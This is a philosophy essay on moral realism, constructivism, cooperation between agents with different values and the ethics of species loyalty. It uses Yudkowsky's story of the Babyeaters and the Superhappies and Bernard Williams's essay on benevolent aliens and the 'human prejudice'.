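The opening post of that discussion attacks a stronger view, that every sufficiently intelligent and well-informed being would agree about how the universe should be and would help to bring it about. The Babyeaters are a good counterexample to that view, but most realists don't hold it. Chappell says only that morality involves standards common to all *fully reasonable* agents, and he allows that some agents may never become reasonable. Similarly, outside ethics, a mind might prefer complicated explanations to simple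 ones and treat each failure as a sign that it was on the right track. Nobody could argue it out of the habit, but most people would still say it was reasoning badly.

In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) examines several arguments from disagreement against realism and finds that some clearly fail, while the rest pose challenges that realists may well be able to meet. If Babyeaters existed, that would not by itself show that there was no fact about whether to eat children, just as Biko's followers did not show that there was no fact about 91.

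But the sorters had a way to check their answers, and it is not obvious how humans and Babyeaters could check theirs. Naturalists sometimes answer Moral Twin Earth by saying that both populations would converge if they corrected their mistakes. Chappell presents them with a dilemma. If correcting mistakes only means becoming consistent and well informed, there is little reason to expect agreement, and the Babyeaters already know that their children suffer. If it also means coming to care about the right things, someone has to say which things are right to care about, which was the original question.

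Sharon Street's "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) raises a related problem for moral realists. Natural selection shaped what humans value. If it did so without regard to the moral facts, human values would match those facts only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists could reply that selection favoured creatures who could perceive moral facts, but Street argues that this is a poor scientific explanation, because valuing one's children helps genes spread whether or not it is objectively good. Darwin had already imagined people who evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, and whose unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The Babyeaters also evolved values unlike ours, and they would be just as confident that evolution had led them to the moral truth.

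Realists can reply that all reasoning has to start from something, and that nobody can check their own judgement without using it. That is fair, but the Babyeaters can give the same reply. A realist can be sure that the two species are not both right about the winnowing and still have no neutral evidence about which one is wrong.

Street's dilemma works only if the values that evolution might have produced contradict each other. On Yudkowsky's view they don't, because a species with other values would have been talking about something other than morality, so humans were not lucky to evolve to care about what is right. Realists hold that humans and the Babyeaters do disagree about morality, but they then have to explain why humans were the ones who evolved the correct values.

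### Reasons that depend on the agent

Street concluded that no species had found the uniquely correct values, because no reasons exist independently of every agent's standpoint. According to her constructivism, something is a reason for an agent if the judgement that it is a reason would withstand scrutiny in light of the agent's other judgements about reasons. A fully coherent Babyeater who valued the winnowing above all would therefore have good reason to carry it out, and would be making no mistake. Yudkowsky would say that the Babyeater should not eat the child but does not care what it should do, whereas Street would say that it should eat the child, in the sense of "should" that concerns its own reasons.

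Street accepts the same conclusion about stranger cases. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this obviously irrational. In a 2009 paper, Street argued that if we describe such a creature in enough detail, it will seem very odd but not mistaken. Chappell responded in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Street had overlooked a third way of understanding the man. In one of the versions Street considers, the man's preferences change at midnight, so his earlier preferences conflict with the ones he has on Tuesday.

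A Babyeater goes through a change like that when it grows up, since it runs from its parents as a child but later approves of the chase. Street's theory attaches reasons to individual agents, not species, so the child has good reason to run even though the adult has reason to catch it. Some adults may also be wrong about their own reasons. Babyeater parents love their children, and if a parent's love would outlast its loyalty to the tribe once it had thought everything through, that parent has most reason to be merciful. So the heretics whom the Babyeaters execute may have understood their own reasons correctly.

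An unwelcome consequence of the view is that some monsters make no mistake. Street accepts this even for an ideally coherent Caligula who wants only to torture people. Humans would still have excellent reasons, from their own standpoint, to lock him up. A realist would add that he is wrong in a way he would have reason to acknowledge, but Street denies this.

### Equal standing without equal weight

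Street's view comes closest to giving the two species equal standing, because it implies that if two agents are fully coherent, neither one's values are more correct than the other's. But it does not require either agent to count the other's preferences equally with its own. Suppose humans want to hollow out an asteroid for homes and pebble sorters want to crush it into gravel. A human who weighs the two wishes must decide how much weight to give each. On Street's view, equal weights are more correct than a ratio of a hundred to one only by the standards of somebody who values impartiality.

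The mistake is to treat the absence of a ranking as a tie. The number 7 is not greener than 8, but that doesn't make them equally green. A judge has to begin a custody case without favouring either parent because impartiality is part of her job, but Street's theory doesn't require every agent to be impartial. A human whose values, after reflection, included impartiality between all minds would have reason to give the sorters equal weight, but a human with different values might not.

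Yudkowsky's view leads to a similar conclusion. How much humans should give up to satisfy the sorters' wishes is a question about what is right. The human standard of what is right may well include some kindness towards creatures whose goals seem strange to humans, but it is unlikely to require humans to value heaps of pebbles as highly as homes.

Realism denies the Babyeaters equal standing, but it gives humans more reason to listen to them than Street's and Yudkowsky's views do. If two thermometers in one room read 18 and 22 degrees and there is no reason to trust one more than the other, the sensible estimate is 20. A realist thinks human and Babyeater consciences are both ways of detecting the same facts, so she should lose some confidence when they differ, unless she has independent grounds for trusting her own. She would be treating the Babyeaters' opinions as evidence, which is different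 from giving weight to their wishes, and she could stop if she found that their conscience was unreliable. For Street and Yudkowsky, the two consciences track different things, as a thermometer and a clock do, so a difference between them is no reason to correct either one.

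## The destroyed star: refusing the plan and cooperating across values

Whatever the word "right" refers to, Akon's crew has to answer the Superhappies. Their answer is a test of equal rule, because the humans had been discussing how to change the Babyeaters by force, and now a stronger species wants to change the humans.

### Two endings and an epilogue

While the crew debates, the ship's engineer finds that one physical constant is ten billion times larger in the Babyeaters' scientific archive than in human textbooks. Human physicists had hidden the true value because it means that any ship with a medium-sized drive can blow up a star, destroying all the wormholes that lead there. The pilot wants to blow up the star where the three ships have met. This would kill the crew but keep the Superhappies out of human space. Akon points out that it would also cut them off from the Babyeaters, whose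 children would go on dying. He tells the Lady 3rd that he is inclined to accept her plan.

The Superhappies destroy the Babyeater ship and leave, expecting to spend several weeks transforming the Babyeaters before they turn to humanity. The pilot lunges at Akon and the Confessor draws a stun gun, and the two endings differ in whom he stuns.

If he stuns the pilot, the agreement stands. Weeks later, crowds on Earth watch the Superhappy ships arrive. The ships, once hideous, now look like shimmering crystal because the Superhappies have already changed their own tastes, as they promised. Many people have killed themselves to avoid the change, and many parents have killed their children, although the government tried to stop them. Nobody told the Superhappies, who would have intervened. Akon expects the survivors to regret these deaths far more once they think like Superhappies, just as they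 will regret not having eaten the infants' bodies. He pinches his arm hard to feel pain one last time, and lives happily from then on.

In the other ending, which *Seq Rerun True Ending* dates to 5 February 2009, the Confessor stuns Akon. He admits that Akon was sane, but Akon was also honest and would have kept his word. The ship returns to Huygens, a human colony of fifteen billion people, and starts to blow up the colony's star. This would cut off the Superhappies' only known route to Earth but leave open their route to the Babyeaters, so they could still save the children. A reader had proposed this solution in the discussion of the fifth part, which met Yudkowsky's condition for making it the "True" ending.

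The crew gives the colony 3 hours and 41 minutes' warning. The colony's president says this is too little time to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children, but that eight hours would be enough for everyone. She threatens to destroy the ship unless it waits nine hours, and her own Confessor stuns her. The crew's final report ends with the pilot shouting, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

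The epilogue covers the nine minutes before the blast reaches the ship. Other ships full of children are stranded nearby because they waited a moment too long to take on one more child. The engineer has just destroyed his home planet. He could ask the former Confessor to stun him but would rather stay awake, because if hurting is such a crime, "then the Superhappies are right." The former Confessor reveals that he raped and murdered a girl five centuries earlier, when he was seventeen, and wonders whether saving humanity makes up for it. He also remarks that people can kill billions by pressing a button if they believe it is right, whether or not it is. The blast cuts him off mid-word.

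### The charge of inconsistency

In the second ending, humans kill fifteen billion of their own people to escape a forced change to human nature. Yet the crew's best plan for the Babyeaters had been to force a change on them, and to sterilise or imprison the adults. The humans also deliberately leave the Superhappies' route to the Babyeaters open, relying on the Superhappies to force on another species the kind of change that humans refuse for themselves.

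When Akon begins to ask what the analogous treatment of humans would be, the Master of Fandom tells him that people on the ship have already raised the question many times.

The charge of inconsistency fits humanity as a whole better than any one character. Akon takes the parallel seriously and accepts the plan. The pilot rejects the plan, but he never claimed to treat aliens as he would want them to treat him. A reader who approves of both rescuing the Babyeater children and refusing the Superhappies is more open to the charge.

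One possible explanation is that the harms differ greatly in size. Since each death takes about a month, the pilot's figure of ten children a year per adult means that ten children are dying at any moment for every twelve adults. In Akon's society, children break their fingers and adults have their hearts broken, but no one suffers anything close to this. Humans could therefore adopt a rule that a stronger species may step in when the suffering is bad enough, and sincerely accept that the rule applies to them too.

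But an equal rule leaves open how bad is bad enough, and each species will be tempted to set the threshold just above its own practices. The Superhappies set theirs very low. The Lady 3rd promises to answer any child who suffers pain and calls for it to stop, even if this takes 65,536 ships. The Babyeaters would presumably exempt the winnowing because they put duty above suffering, and humans reason similarly when they accept pain in order to remain human.

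It would be fairer to measure a harm by what the sufferer would give up to make the pain stop. A child in a Babyeater's stomach would presumably give up nearly anything. A child with a broken finger would gladly take an injection, but might not agree to become a different kind of creature. By this measure the two harms differ, and what each child would give up also limits what a rescuer may do to help.

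A different explanation is that human adults have consented to keep their pain, while the Babyeater children have not consented to die. But human children have not consented to their pain either, as the Lady 3rd told Akon, and he finds her reply hard to dismiss. Alone with the Confessor, he wonders why humans only partially numb the finger of a ten-year-old who is screaming in front of them.

He could say that pain teaches children to avoid injury, and people born unable to feel it do often hurt themselves badly. But the Superhappies could probably design a warning signal that didn't hurt. He could also say that children who grew up without pain would become adults whom present humans wouldn't recognise as their own, but a Babyeater could say much the same about children who grew up without the winnowing.

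So if humans rely on either the size of the harm or the lack of consent, they can consistently refuse most of the Superhappies' plan, but they have to accept some of it for human children. They would have to accept painkillers, even over the parents' objections, and perhaps the reader's suggestion that pain be off by default until a person is old enough to switch it on. Neither argument allows the Superhappies to remove embarrassment and heartbreak from adults who want to keep them, or to make humans eat infants.

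The argument from consent also counts against the way the humans refuse. Nobody asked the fifteen billion people of Huygens, many of them children, whether they agreed to die for human nature. The crew told the president that the aliens were skilled in biotechnology and had incompatible values, and let her think the worst. The crew members die too, so they are not demanding a sacrifice that they would refuse to make themselves, but being willing to die for a cause doesn't give a person the right to kill others for it.

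The suicides complicate this comparison. A quarter of Akon's crew had killed themselves, and he thought the rate on Earth would probably be higher. If a quarter of all humans killed themselves, acceptance would cause more than fifteen billion deaths if the total population exceeded sixty billion, the equivalent of four colonies the size of Huygens. But the crew could not have known the rate when it acted, and most of the adults who died under acceptance chose their deaths, unlike the people of Huygens.

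### No promise to break

An asymmetrist can answer the charge of inconsistency more directly. She would be inconsistent only if her commitments conflicted, and she never promised to do only what she would accept from others. She judges both cases by her own values, under which it is good to stop adults from eating children and bad to stop people from grieving for their dead. Similarly, someone who would use force to free a hostage but resist a kidnapper's force isn't contradicting herself.

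The Confessor takes this line when Akon asks him whether humanity went wrong. He says the Superhappies do "the Super Happy thing to do", which is no evidence about what is right, because they aren't asking the same question. He then asks whether Akon would want a life without pain or sorrow. Akon says he wouldn't, really. The Confessor tells Akon that he has judged, and asks what else there is.

This clears the asymmetrist of inconsistency, but she can no longer complain that the Superhappies are breaking a rule that she keeps. She can call their plan wrong, but they can agree that it is wrong in the human sense of the word and carry on. If she wants them to stop, she needs to offer them something, frighten them or find a rule that both sides have reason to follow.

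### Cooperating with a paperclip maker

Akon refused to fire on the Babyeaters because he saw their standoff as a prisoner's dilemma. Most textbook versions of the dilemma involve two criminals or two people playing for money. Yudkowsky thought these versions were misleading because readers tend to feel some sympathy for the other player and so find mutual cooperation attractive in itself. In "The True Prisoner's Dilemma" (2008), he designed a case without that attraction.

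Four billion humans have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. Humans can produce the substance only by working with a machine from another universe, which wants it for making paperclips. The machine cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe. The two sides have never met before and never will again. Each gets one chance to seize extra substance for itself, but doing so destroys some of the supply.

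| | Machine cooperates | Machine seizes |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips made | No lives saved, 3 paperclips made |
| Humans seize | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips made | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip made |

Humans save a billion more lives by seizing, whatever the machine does. Most people would say that the best outcome is the one in which humans seize and the machine cooperates, because it seems outrageous to give up a billion lives for two paperclips. But the machine cares as little about human lives as humans care about paperclips, and it can reason in the same way. If both sides follow this reasoning, both seize, and humans save one billion people when they could have saved two billion.

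Suppose the two sides reason so similarly that they will probably make the same choice, and let p be the probability that they do. If the humans cooperate, they can expect to save 2p billion people. If they seize, they can expect to save

1 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 2p

billion. Cooperating is better when 2p is greater than 3 − 2p, which means when p is above 3/4. The number of paperclips doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation. Humans would need to know what the machine wants in order to predict it, but they could give its wishes no weight at all and still have reason to cooperate. Cooperation of this kind therefore doesn't depend on equal weight or on respect for the other side's goal.

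Many decision theorists reject the calculation. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice brings about, and the humans' choice doesn't bring about the machine's. Whatever the machine does, seizing saves a billion more people. Defenders of the calculation reply that agents who think this way keep ending up with the worse of the two outcomes in which both sides make the same choice. Yudkowsky partly agrees with the defenders. He thinks rational agents can cooperate even in a single encounter if each will cooperate only when it expects the other to.

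The dispute matters less if the two sides meet repeatedly or can sign an enforceable treaty. One side's choice then affects the other's, so even a causal decision theorist will often cooperate.

The destruction of Huygens looks like a failure to cooperate in this sense. The Superhappies left the humans alone because Akon had accepted their plan, and the Confessor stunned him so that he couldn't keep his word. As a result, the humans lost fifteen billion people, and the Superhappies lost all chance of relieving human pain, which is what they wanted most from humanity. Both might have preferred a deal in which human adults stayed as they were and the Superhappies treated the children. One reader thought the humans should have threatened to destroy Huygens to get a better deal, but the Superhappies might have disabled the ship as soon as they heard the threat.

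Readers disagreed about who defected first. Some thought the Superhappies did, when they destroyed a Babyeater ship that had not fired on anyone. The Lady 3rd's defence is that her ship had promised the Babyeaters nothing. If that is a good defence, the pilot could use it too, because only Akon had promised the Superhappies anything.

### Treating weaker species as one hopes stronger ones will

The reader who opposed a war on the Babyeaters worried about how a stronger species might treat humans. Another reader had suggested that the logic of the prisoner's dilemma might apply, so that humans who spare weaker species could expect stronger ones to spare them in turn.

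The argument appeals to self-interest and so might persuade an asymmetrist, but it is incomplete. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player can hurt the other. Here, the humans can hurt the Babyeaters and the Superhappies can hurt the humans, so the species that benefits from human restraint is not the one that might show restraint in return. If humans spare the Babyeaters, the children go on dying, which is a loss by human values. Humans gain only if their restraint makes it more likely that a stronger species will spare them.

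Suppose that being spared is worth 10 units to the humans and that they lose 3 by sparing the Babyeaters. Sparing the Babyeaters then benefits the humans overall only if it raises their own chance of being spared by more than 30 percentage points. If the stronger species would have done the same thing anyway, the humans lose 3 and gain nothing. Similarly, a shopkeeper who never overcharges children may hope that his bank will treat him equally well, but the bank sets its fees without knowing how he treats his customers.

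The argument is weaker if every species knows how strong it is relative to the others. The strongest species has nobody to fear, so it gains nothing by restraint. The second strongest knows this and expects no mercy from the strongest, however it treats weaker species, so it gains nothing either. The same reasoning applies to each weaker species in turn. It can't begin if no species knows whether a stronger one exists, but each species still needs some reason to think that its own restraint is correlated with that of the others.

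There are several ways to supply the missing link. One reader expected species to sign a mutual defence treaty, because each might someday meet a more powerful one. A stronger species might also look at how humans had treated others before deciding how to treat them. The Superhappies learn of Akon's restraint and remark on it, but it makes no visible difference to the plan they offer. They want to relieve pain, and Akon's treatment of the Babyeaters gives them no reason to want that less.

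The gap doesn't matter to someone who bases the argument on fairness alone, not self-interest. She holds that humans should spare weaker species because humans would want to be spared in their place, whether or not anyone ever repays them. But her argument assumes the equal rule, so it gives an asymmetrist who rejects that rule no new reason to accept it.

### Correlated decisions

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) describes a basis for cooperation that requires no contact between the parties. If the universe is large enough, or if there are many universes, there are probably a great many agents who think about decisions much as we do but have other values. When one of these agents makes a choice, it gets evidence that others who reason the same way will make the corresponding choice. If it decides to give some weight to their values,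 they have probably decided to give some weight to its values. Oesterheld concludes that such agents have reason to pursue a compromise between all their values, each in its own part of the universe.

The ten civilisations in the earlier example show how this would work. A civilisation that compromises loses 7 at home, where it scores 3 instead of 10. For each other civilisation that compromises because of the same reasoning, it gains 2, since that territory now scores 3 by its values instead of 1. Let d be the amount by which its own decision to compromise raises the probability that any given other civilisation does so too. With nine others, compromise is better when

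9 × 2 × d > 7

so d must be above about 39 per cent. With 999 others, d need only be above about a third of one per cent. A large number of distant partners can therefore make up for a very weak correlation with each of them, and this is why the size of the universe matters to the argument.

The argument also doesn't require the agents who receive help to be the ones who give it, so it could support restraint towards a weaker species, as long as the reasoning behind that restraint is common enough among stronger species.

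A causal decision theorist will reject all of this for the same reason as before, and more firmly, because a treaty is impossible with beings no signal will ever reach. Others accept the principle but doubt that the correlation exists. In 1983 the writer Douglas Hofstadter, who called this kind of reasoning "superrationality", asked twenty acquaintances to play a prisoner's dilemma in which each made a single choice that applied against all nineteen others. Six cooperated and fourteen defected. The defectors earned $43 each, but everyone would have earned $57 if all twenty had cooperated. Even thoughtful people facing the same problem at the same time didn't choose alike. The Lady 3rd may be right that Akon's decision is strong evidence of what other human leaders will decide, but it is much weaker evidence of what a crystalline alien will decide.

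Oesterheld can reply that a tiny correlation is enough if there are enough partners. But the argument also works only if each agent cares about what happens in places it will never see and has some idea of what the others want there. A human who cares only about her own planet gains nothing from a distant compromise. And if humans guess wrong about which values are common, they may make sacrifices that please nobody.

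Even if the argument succeeds, it supports giving weight to the values of agents who would do the same in return, which is not the equal weight symmetrists have in mind. The Babyeater adults might qualify if they reasoned this way. Their children, who have no power over anybody and make no such decisions, would count only because other agents happen to care about them.

### The cosmic host

Nick Bostrom takes a related idea further in "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host". He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have the most influence over existence at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations in distant regions, the operators of a simulation in which humans live, or a god. Bostrom thinks such beings may well have preferences or agreements that amount to norms for everyone, much as a society's customs are norms for a newcomer. He suggests that if humans build a superintelligent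 AI, it should be a good citizen of this larger community.

Bostrom gives both prudential and moral reasons for following such norms. The prudential reason is that powerful beings may be able to help or harm us. The moral reason is that a species, like a person, could be selfish or arrogant. A person is selfish if she pursues only her own interests, and arrogant if she overrides her society's customs because she is sure of her own convictions. Bostrom thinks humans, who are probably weak newcomers, should be humble about insisting that their own norms prevail.

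An asymmetrist could accept the prudential reason without changing her values, just as a traveller obeys foreign laws to stay out of prison. But that reason applies only if the host exists, cares what humans do and can tell whether they comply. Humans also don't know what the host wants. For any norm it might enforce, one can imagine a host that enforces the opposite, so the argument works only if there is some reason to think certain norms are more likely than others. Bostrom could point to rules that nearly any lasting community would need, such as keeping agreements and not destroying one's neighbours. Akon reasons similarly that a species that couldn't cooperate would have blown up its own stars long before anybody met it.

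That kind of selection shows only that members of each species can live with one another, which gives little reason to expect peace between species. Of the three ships that meet at the nova, two hold their fire, and the third destroys a vessel that had done nothing to it.

The moral reason has a different weakness. The host's norms reflect the wishes of the most powerful beings, and power doesn't make a norm right. If Babyeaters ran most of the universe, a humble newcomer would have to consider eating her children. Bostrom could answer that humility requires taking the host's norms seriously, not obeying them whatever they are. But the newcomer would still have only her own values to use in deciding which norms to follow.

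## Bernard Williams's benevolent aliens: siding with one's own species

Bernard Williams thought that the newcomer has a reason, apart from her values, to side with her own species: she belongs to it. Williams, who also attacked the relativist case for leaving other societies alone, argued for this in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, three years after his death.

Williams was answering the charge of speciesism. Richard Ryder coined the word in the 1970s and, as *Science and Speciesism* recounts, the philosopher Peter Singer popularised it as a name for bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Critics compare this bias to racism and sexism. When people hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware the occupants are, but the critics think "because she's human" is no better a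 reason than "because he's white".

### Important to whom

Williams agrees with the critics that humans have no special importance to the universe. He goes further and says there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. Someone who puts humans first may therefore mean only that humans matter more to us, without believing that they matter more to the universe.

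Williams also uses his rejection of a cosmic point of view against his critics. Singer would base moral consideration on properties such as self-awareness, rationality and the capacity to suffer, rather than on being human. If these properties count because humans care about them, then being human can count too, because humans also care about that. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, Williams thinks the critic is relying on the cosmic point of view again. Insects have also evolved in spectacular ways, and no cosmic standard makes literature better than metamorphosis.

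The bioethicist Julian Savulescu rejects this choice. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes him as saying that someone's pain gives us a reason to relieve it because pain is bad, whether or not we disapprove of it. Savulescu adds that this requires no god or cosmic order. Grau replies that if such reasons exist, one of them might be a reason to care about fellow humans. Savulescu is right that Singer's side need not believe that the universe cares about us, but Grau is right that this doesn't tell us which reasons exist. Their dispute resembles the one between moral realists and Sharon Street.

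Williams has a weaker argument against the impartial observer, an imaginary figure many utilitarians use to correct for bias. The observer takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams says that anyone who really did this, even for a few seconds, would find it unbearable and would destroy the planet to end it. Singer and Savulescu both answer that the observer would take on everyone's happiness too. Grau defends Williams with a scene from Dostoevsky in which Alyosha Karamazov refuses to create a happy world if it requires torturing one child to death. But even if no sane person could bear to feel all the world's pain, comparing outcomes may not require feeling them, just as an insurer can add up a city's fire losses without feeling any of them.

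### Collaborators and resisters

Near the end of the essay, Williams imagines that aliens land on Earth. He thinks films make such visits too easy to judge, because hostile aliens are usually slimy or metallic and friendly ones are furry or cute. His first example is a benevolent species whose faces seem to be crawling with worms and who want to live very close to us.

In his main example, the aliens are reasonably good-looking, kind and fair. They have run peaceful societies for much longer than humans have, and they have learned that too much cultural independence makes a society unstable. So they propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some other peculiarities, much as the Superhappies planned to. Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators, who accept the plan on principle, and resisters, who organise under slogans such as "Defend humanity". He then supposes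 that the aliens decide humans can't be reformed, and that their part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone.

Williams doesn't number his steps, but he seems to need these:

1. Someone who rejects the human prejudice has to judge the plan by principles that any rational agent could share, including the aliens.
2. The aliens accept those principles and know more than humans do about how to apply them.
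3. If the aliens find that human peculiarities cause injustice, she can't defend them merely because they are hers.
4. If the aliens find that humanity itself is the obstacle, she can't defend humanity merely because it is hers.
5. She may still be reluctant to agree, but she can't be sure that her reluctance isn't another self-serving prejudice.
6. She must therefore be prepared to side with the aliens, or else admit that being human gives her a reason to side with humans.

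Williams ends the argument by asking, "Which side are you on?"

The fourth step is the doubtful one. Shared principles need not require everyone to bring about the best outcome. They might include a rule against killing people who have done nothing to deserve it, and the aliens would break that rule by removing humanity, however much better the region became. A doctor who refuses to kill one patient to save five isn't acting out of loyalty to that patient. A universal rule against altering people's minds without their consent would also protect the resisters from being remade. Williams allows that shared principles might not support the collaborators, since there may be no shared principles for how two very different species should live together, and the best the two species could manage might be a non-aggression pact. So his question is hardest for people who think that good enough results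 can justify killing.

Singer is such a person, and he accepts the conclusion. In the reply Grau quotes, he says it is far-fetched to imagine a fair-minded, far-sighted judge deciding that there was no alternative to removing humans. But if that really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks people should set aside their tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right". This is consistent, and Williams has no further argument against it. He relied on readers finding the conclusion unacceptable, but some philosophers are used to accepting such conclusions. Jeff McMahan, for example, was inclined to think that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to die out.

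Savulescu answers less directly, saying that the humans could resist out of self-interest, just as a man whose country requires him to give up his life might have most reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether a universal moralist could *morally* justify resistance. Savulescu also says that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior beings instead of continuing the human line.

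A gentler version of the case separates species loyalty from self-defence and rights. Suppose the aliens offer every human a long and happy life in exchange for having no children, and everyone freely accepts. Nobody dies early or suffers, and a better species then inherits the Earth. Someone who still thinks humans had a special reason to refuse is closer to Williams than to Singer.

### The same appeal from a racist

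If "they're human" can be a reason by itself, a racist can ask why "they're white" can't be one too. Williams first answers that racists have seldom relied on that reason alone. Once they had to justify themselves, they falsely claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, and these claims helped keep the racist system going. People who favour humans usually offer no such further justification and don't seem to need any.

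Savulescu replies that racists only happen to have relied on false claims. A racist could drop them and say that he simply prefers his own kind. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that Williams admitted the difference might not show that favouring humans is innocent. That is a fair reading of the essay, but it leaves Williams with little reply to a racist who makes no false claims and appeals only to loyalty.

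Williams's second answer is that other animals can't argue back. Humans will always have to act as their trustees, so the only question is how humans should treat them. By contrast, a white man who thinks the only question about black people is how whites should treat them is already prejudiced. This difference is real, but it doesn't apply to the aliens, because they can argue. Williams himself says that anyone who thought the only question was how to treat the aliens would have seriously underestimated the problem.

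Williams also compares the resisters to Basques who defend their identity against assimilation. He notes that people tend to approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups and distrust it in dominant ones, and he accepts that such loyalty often comes with lies and violence. A defender could add that the humans facing the benevolent aliens are the weaker party and want to keep their way of life, whereas a white supremacist wants to keep other people down. But this appeal to loyalty works best when humans are weak, and it would be much less attractive if Akon's crew used it to justify seizing a planet from the Babyeaters.

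The candid racist might also belong to a weak group, so Williams still needs some account of which attachments deserve loyalty and which don't.

### Brothers, strangers and fellow humans

Suppose your brother and two strangers are drowning, and you can save either him or them. Most people think you may save your brother. The strangers' lives give anyone who could save them a reason to do so, which philosophers call an agent-neutral reason. The fact that he is *your* brother gives you another reason, which is agent-relative because a full statement of it has to mention you. Agent-relative reasons can also come from a person's projects. A novelist may spend the afternoon on her own book even if she could do more for literature by editing someone else's.

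Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, use the pier example to show why the racist's appeal fails: you could not justify leaving the two strangers to drown by pointing out that the man on the right was of your own race. They conclude that an attachment gives someone a reason only if it is valuable in some way. The philosopher John Cottingham suggested that a partiality is justified if nearly any plausible plan for human flourishing has a place for it. Love of family passes this test, and he thought the evidence showed that people flourish more without racial partiality. But Pugh and colleagues point out that, on his view, racism would be acceptable if it helped people flourish. Others say that the relationship must be valuable for its own sake.

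Shared humanity does not seem much like a relationship of that kind. You grew up with your brother, and he would be hurt if you swam past him, but you have never met most of the eight billion humans alive. Pugh and colleagues suggest that humans are nevertheless connected by the shared history in which they developed the abilities that make them persons. Chimpanzees shared only the earlier part of that history, and aliens shared none of it.

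They test the idea with two fires. In the first, you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a kindly extraterrestrial with all the abilities of a person, and they think you must save the extraterrestrial. In the second, the human is a person too, and they think it at least plausible that you may choose the human. If so, being human counts for something, but it seems to do little more than break ties. On their account, a human stranger presumably could not outweigh two aliens in the way that a brother can outweigh two strangers.

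A racist may be able to use even this weak reason, since members of a race can also claim a shared history. Pugh and colleagues note that the philosopher Thomas Hurka used shared history to defend partiality towards one's nation. The racist would have to explain why his group's history is the valuable kind, and he would probably struggle, but anyone who favours humanity must explain the same about human history. Pugh and colleagues concede that partiality for humanity may turn out to be a bias no better than racism.

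Family loyalty also has limits that species loyalty should share. You may rescue your drowning brother before a stranger, but you may not take the stranger's life jacket to save him. Loyalty to humans could justify helping them first and refusing the aliens' plan, but it would not justify harming peaceful aliens to benefit humans.

Everyone can have agent-relative reasons. If you may save your brother before the two strangers, their sister may save them before him. A rule that each species may favour its own members therefore treats all species alike and can satisfy equal rule, although it abandons equal weight. It doesn't settle what happens when species clash. Williams discusses Robert Nozick's argument that if humans claim a right to eat less intelligent animals, they would have to grant the same right to visitors who surpassed humans in intelligence by as much as humans surpass those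 animals. Williams thinks it would be crazy to debate the visitors' rights if they proposed to eat us. He quotes the egoist Max Stirner, who wrote that a tiger attacking him was in the right, and so was he in striking it down. Stirner's position gives humans a good enough reason to fight the visitors, but it doesn't give the visitors any reason to stop attacking.

### Ten billion billion insects

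The collaborators' position doesn't depend on aliens. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, the review by Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong that appeared in draft in 2025 and in the journal *Ethics* in April 2026, derives something similar from principles that many philosophers already accept. The first principle is that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for good and bad experiences. Suppose many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. There are about 10^19 insects, so together they count for as much as

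10^19 × 10^−6 = 10^13

humans, which is more than a thousand times the number alive. The welfare of insects could then be humanity's highest ethical priority.

The second principle is that a being deserves at least equal rights if it can consciously deliberate about what to do as well as a human can. If a great many AI systems soon reach that level and have interests opposed to ours, human interests could again lose out.

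The three books under review are *The Moral Circle* by Jeff Sebo, *Animals, Robots, Gods* by Webb Keane and *The Edge of Sentience* by Jonathan Birch. The reviewers argue only that if certain principles are correct, the demotion of humanity follows. They don't say whether readers should accept the demotion or reject the principles.

Williams's view suggests that one could instead accept that insects' experiences matter but give humans extra weight because they are human. With these figures, however, each human would have to count more than a thousand times as much as the first principle allows. The tie-breaking partiality that Pugh and colleagues describe is far weaker than that. Anyone who wants to put humans first would do better to question the principle, perhaps by denying that tiny amounts of experience add up in this way, or that experience is all that matters.

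In a blog post a month before the draft appeared, Schwitzgebel discussed "yayflies", insects from a novel by Ned Beauman that live for a few hours in constant joy. He supposed that a breeding system could produce 100 million a day for the cost of sustaining one human, that each fly would have a millionth of a human lifetime's pleasure, and that there was only one chance in a thousand that the flies felt anything. Over a human life of 100,000 days, the expected pleasure is

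10^8 × 10^5 × 10^−6 × 10^−3 = 10^4

human lifetimes. (The post gives a thousand, but the figures multiply to ten thousand.) Sebo admits that such conclusions are strange. He argues that humans should stay around for now, because wild insects probably suffer a great deal and will need human help. But that protects humans only as caretakers, and Williams's aliens might make better ones.

None of the three authors seems to have published a direct reply to the review. Jonathan Birch has defended a related position in an exchange about animal ethics. O'Brien (2026) sets out the problem in *Ethics for a tragic world*: if insects are sentient, and sentience is enough for robust rights against harm, then much of what humans do is seriously wrong. Birch (2026) maintains in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* that granting such rights to individual insects is untenable. This would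 block an argument based on rights, but the calculation above doesn't rely on rights. To avoid its conclusion, Birch would also have to reject proportional concern or refuse to add up the results.

### Human beings and human values

Savulescu has another objection to species loyalty. He thinks we probably wouldn't be much bothered to discover that half the people around us were made of silicon instead of carbon, and infers that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that Williams was using the everyday idea of a human being, not a biologist's, and that we would go on calling our silicon neighbours human. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu.

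Grau's reply is convincing, but the silicon neighbours presumably count as human because they live among us and care about the same kinds of things. This makes it harder to tell whether the resisters are claiming that humans may favour human *beings* or human *values*.

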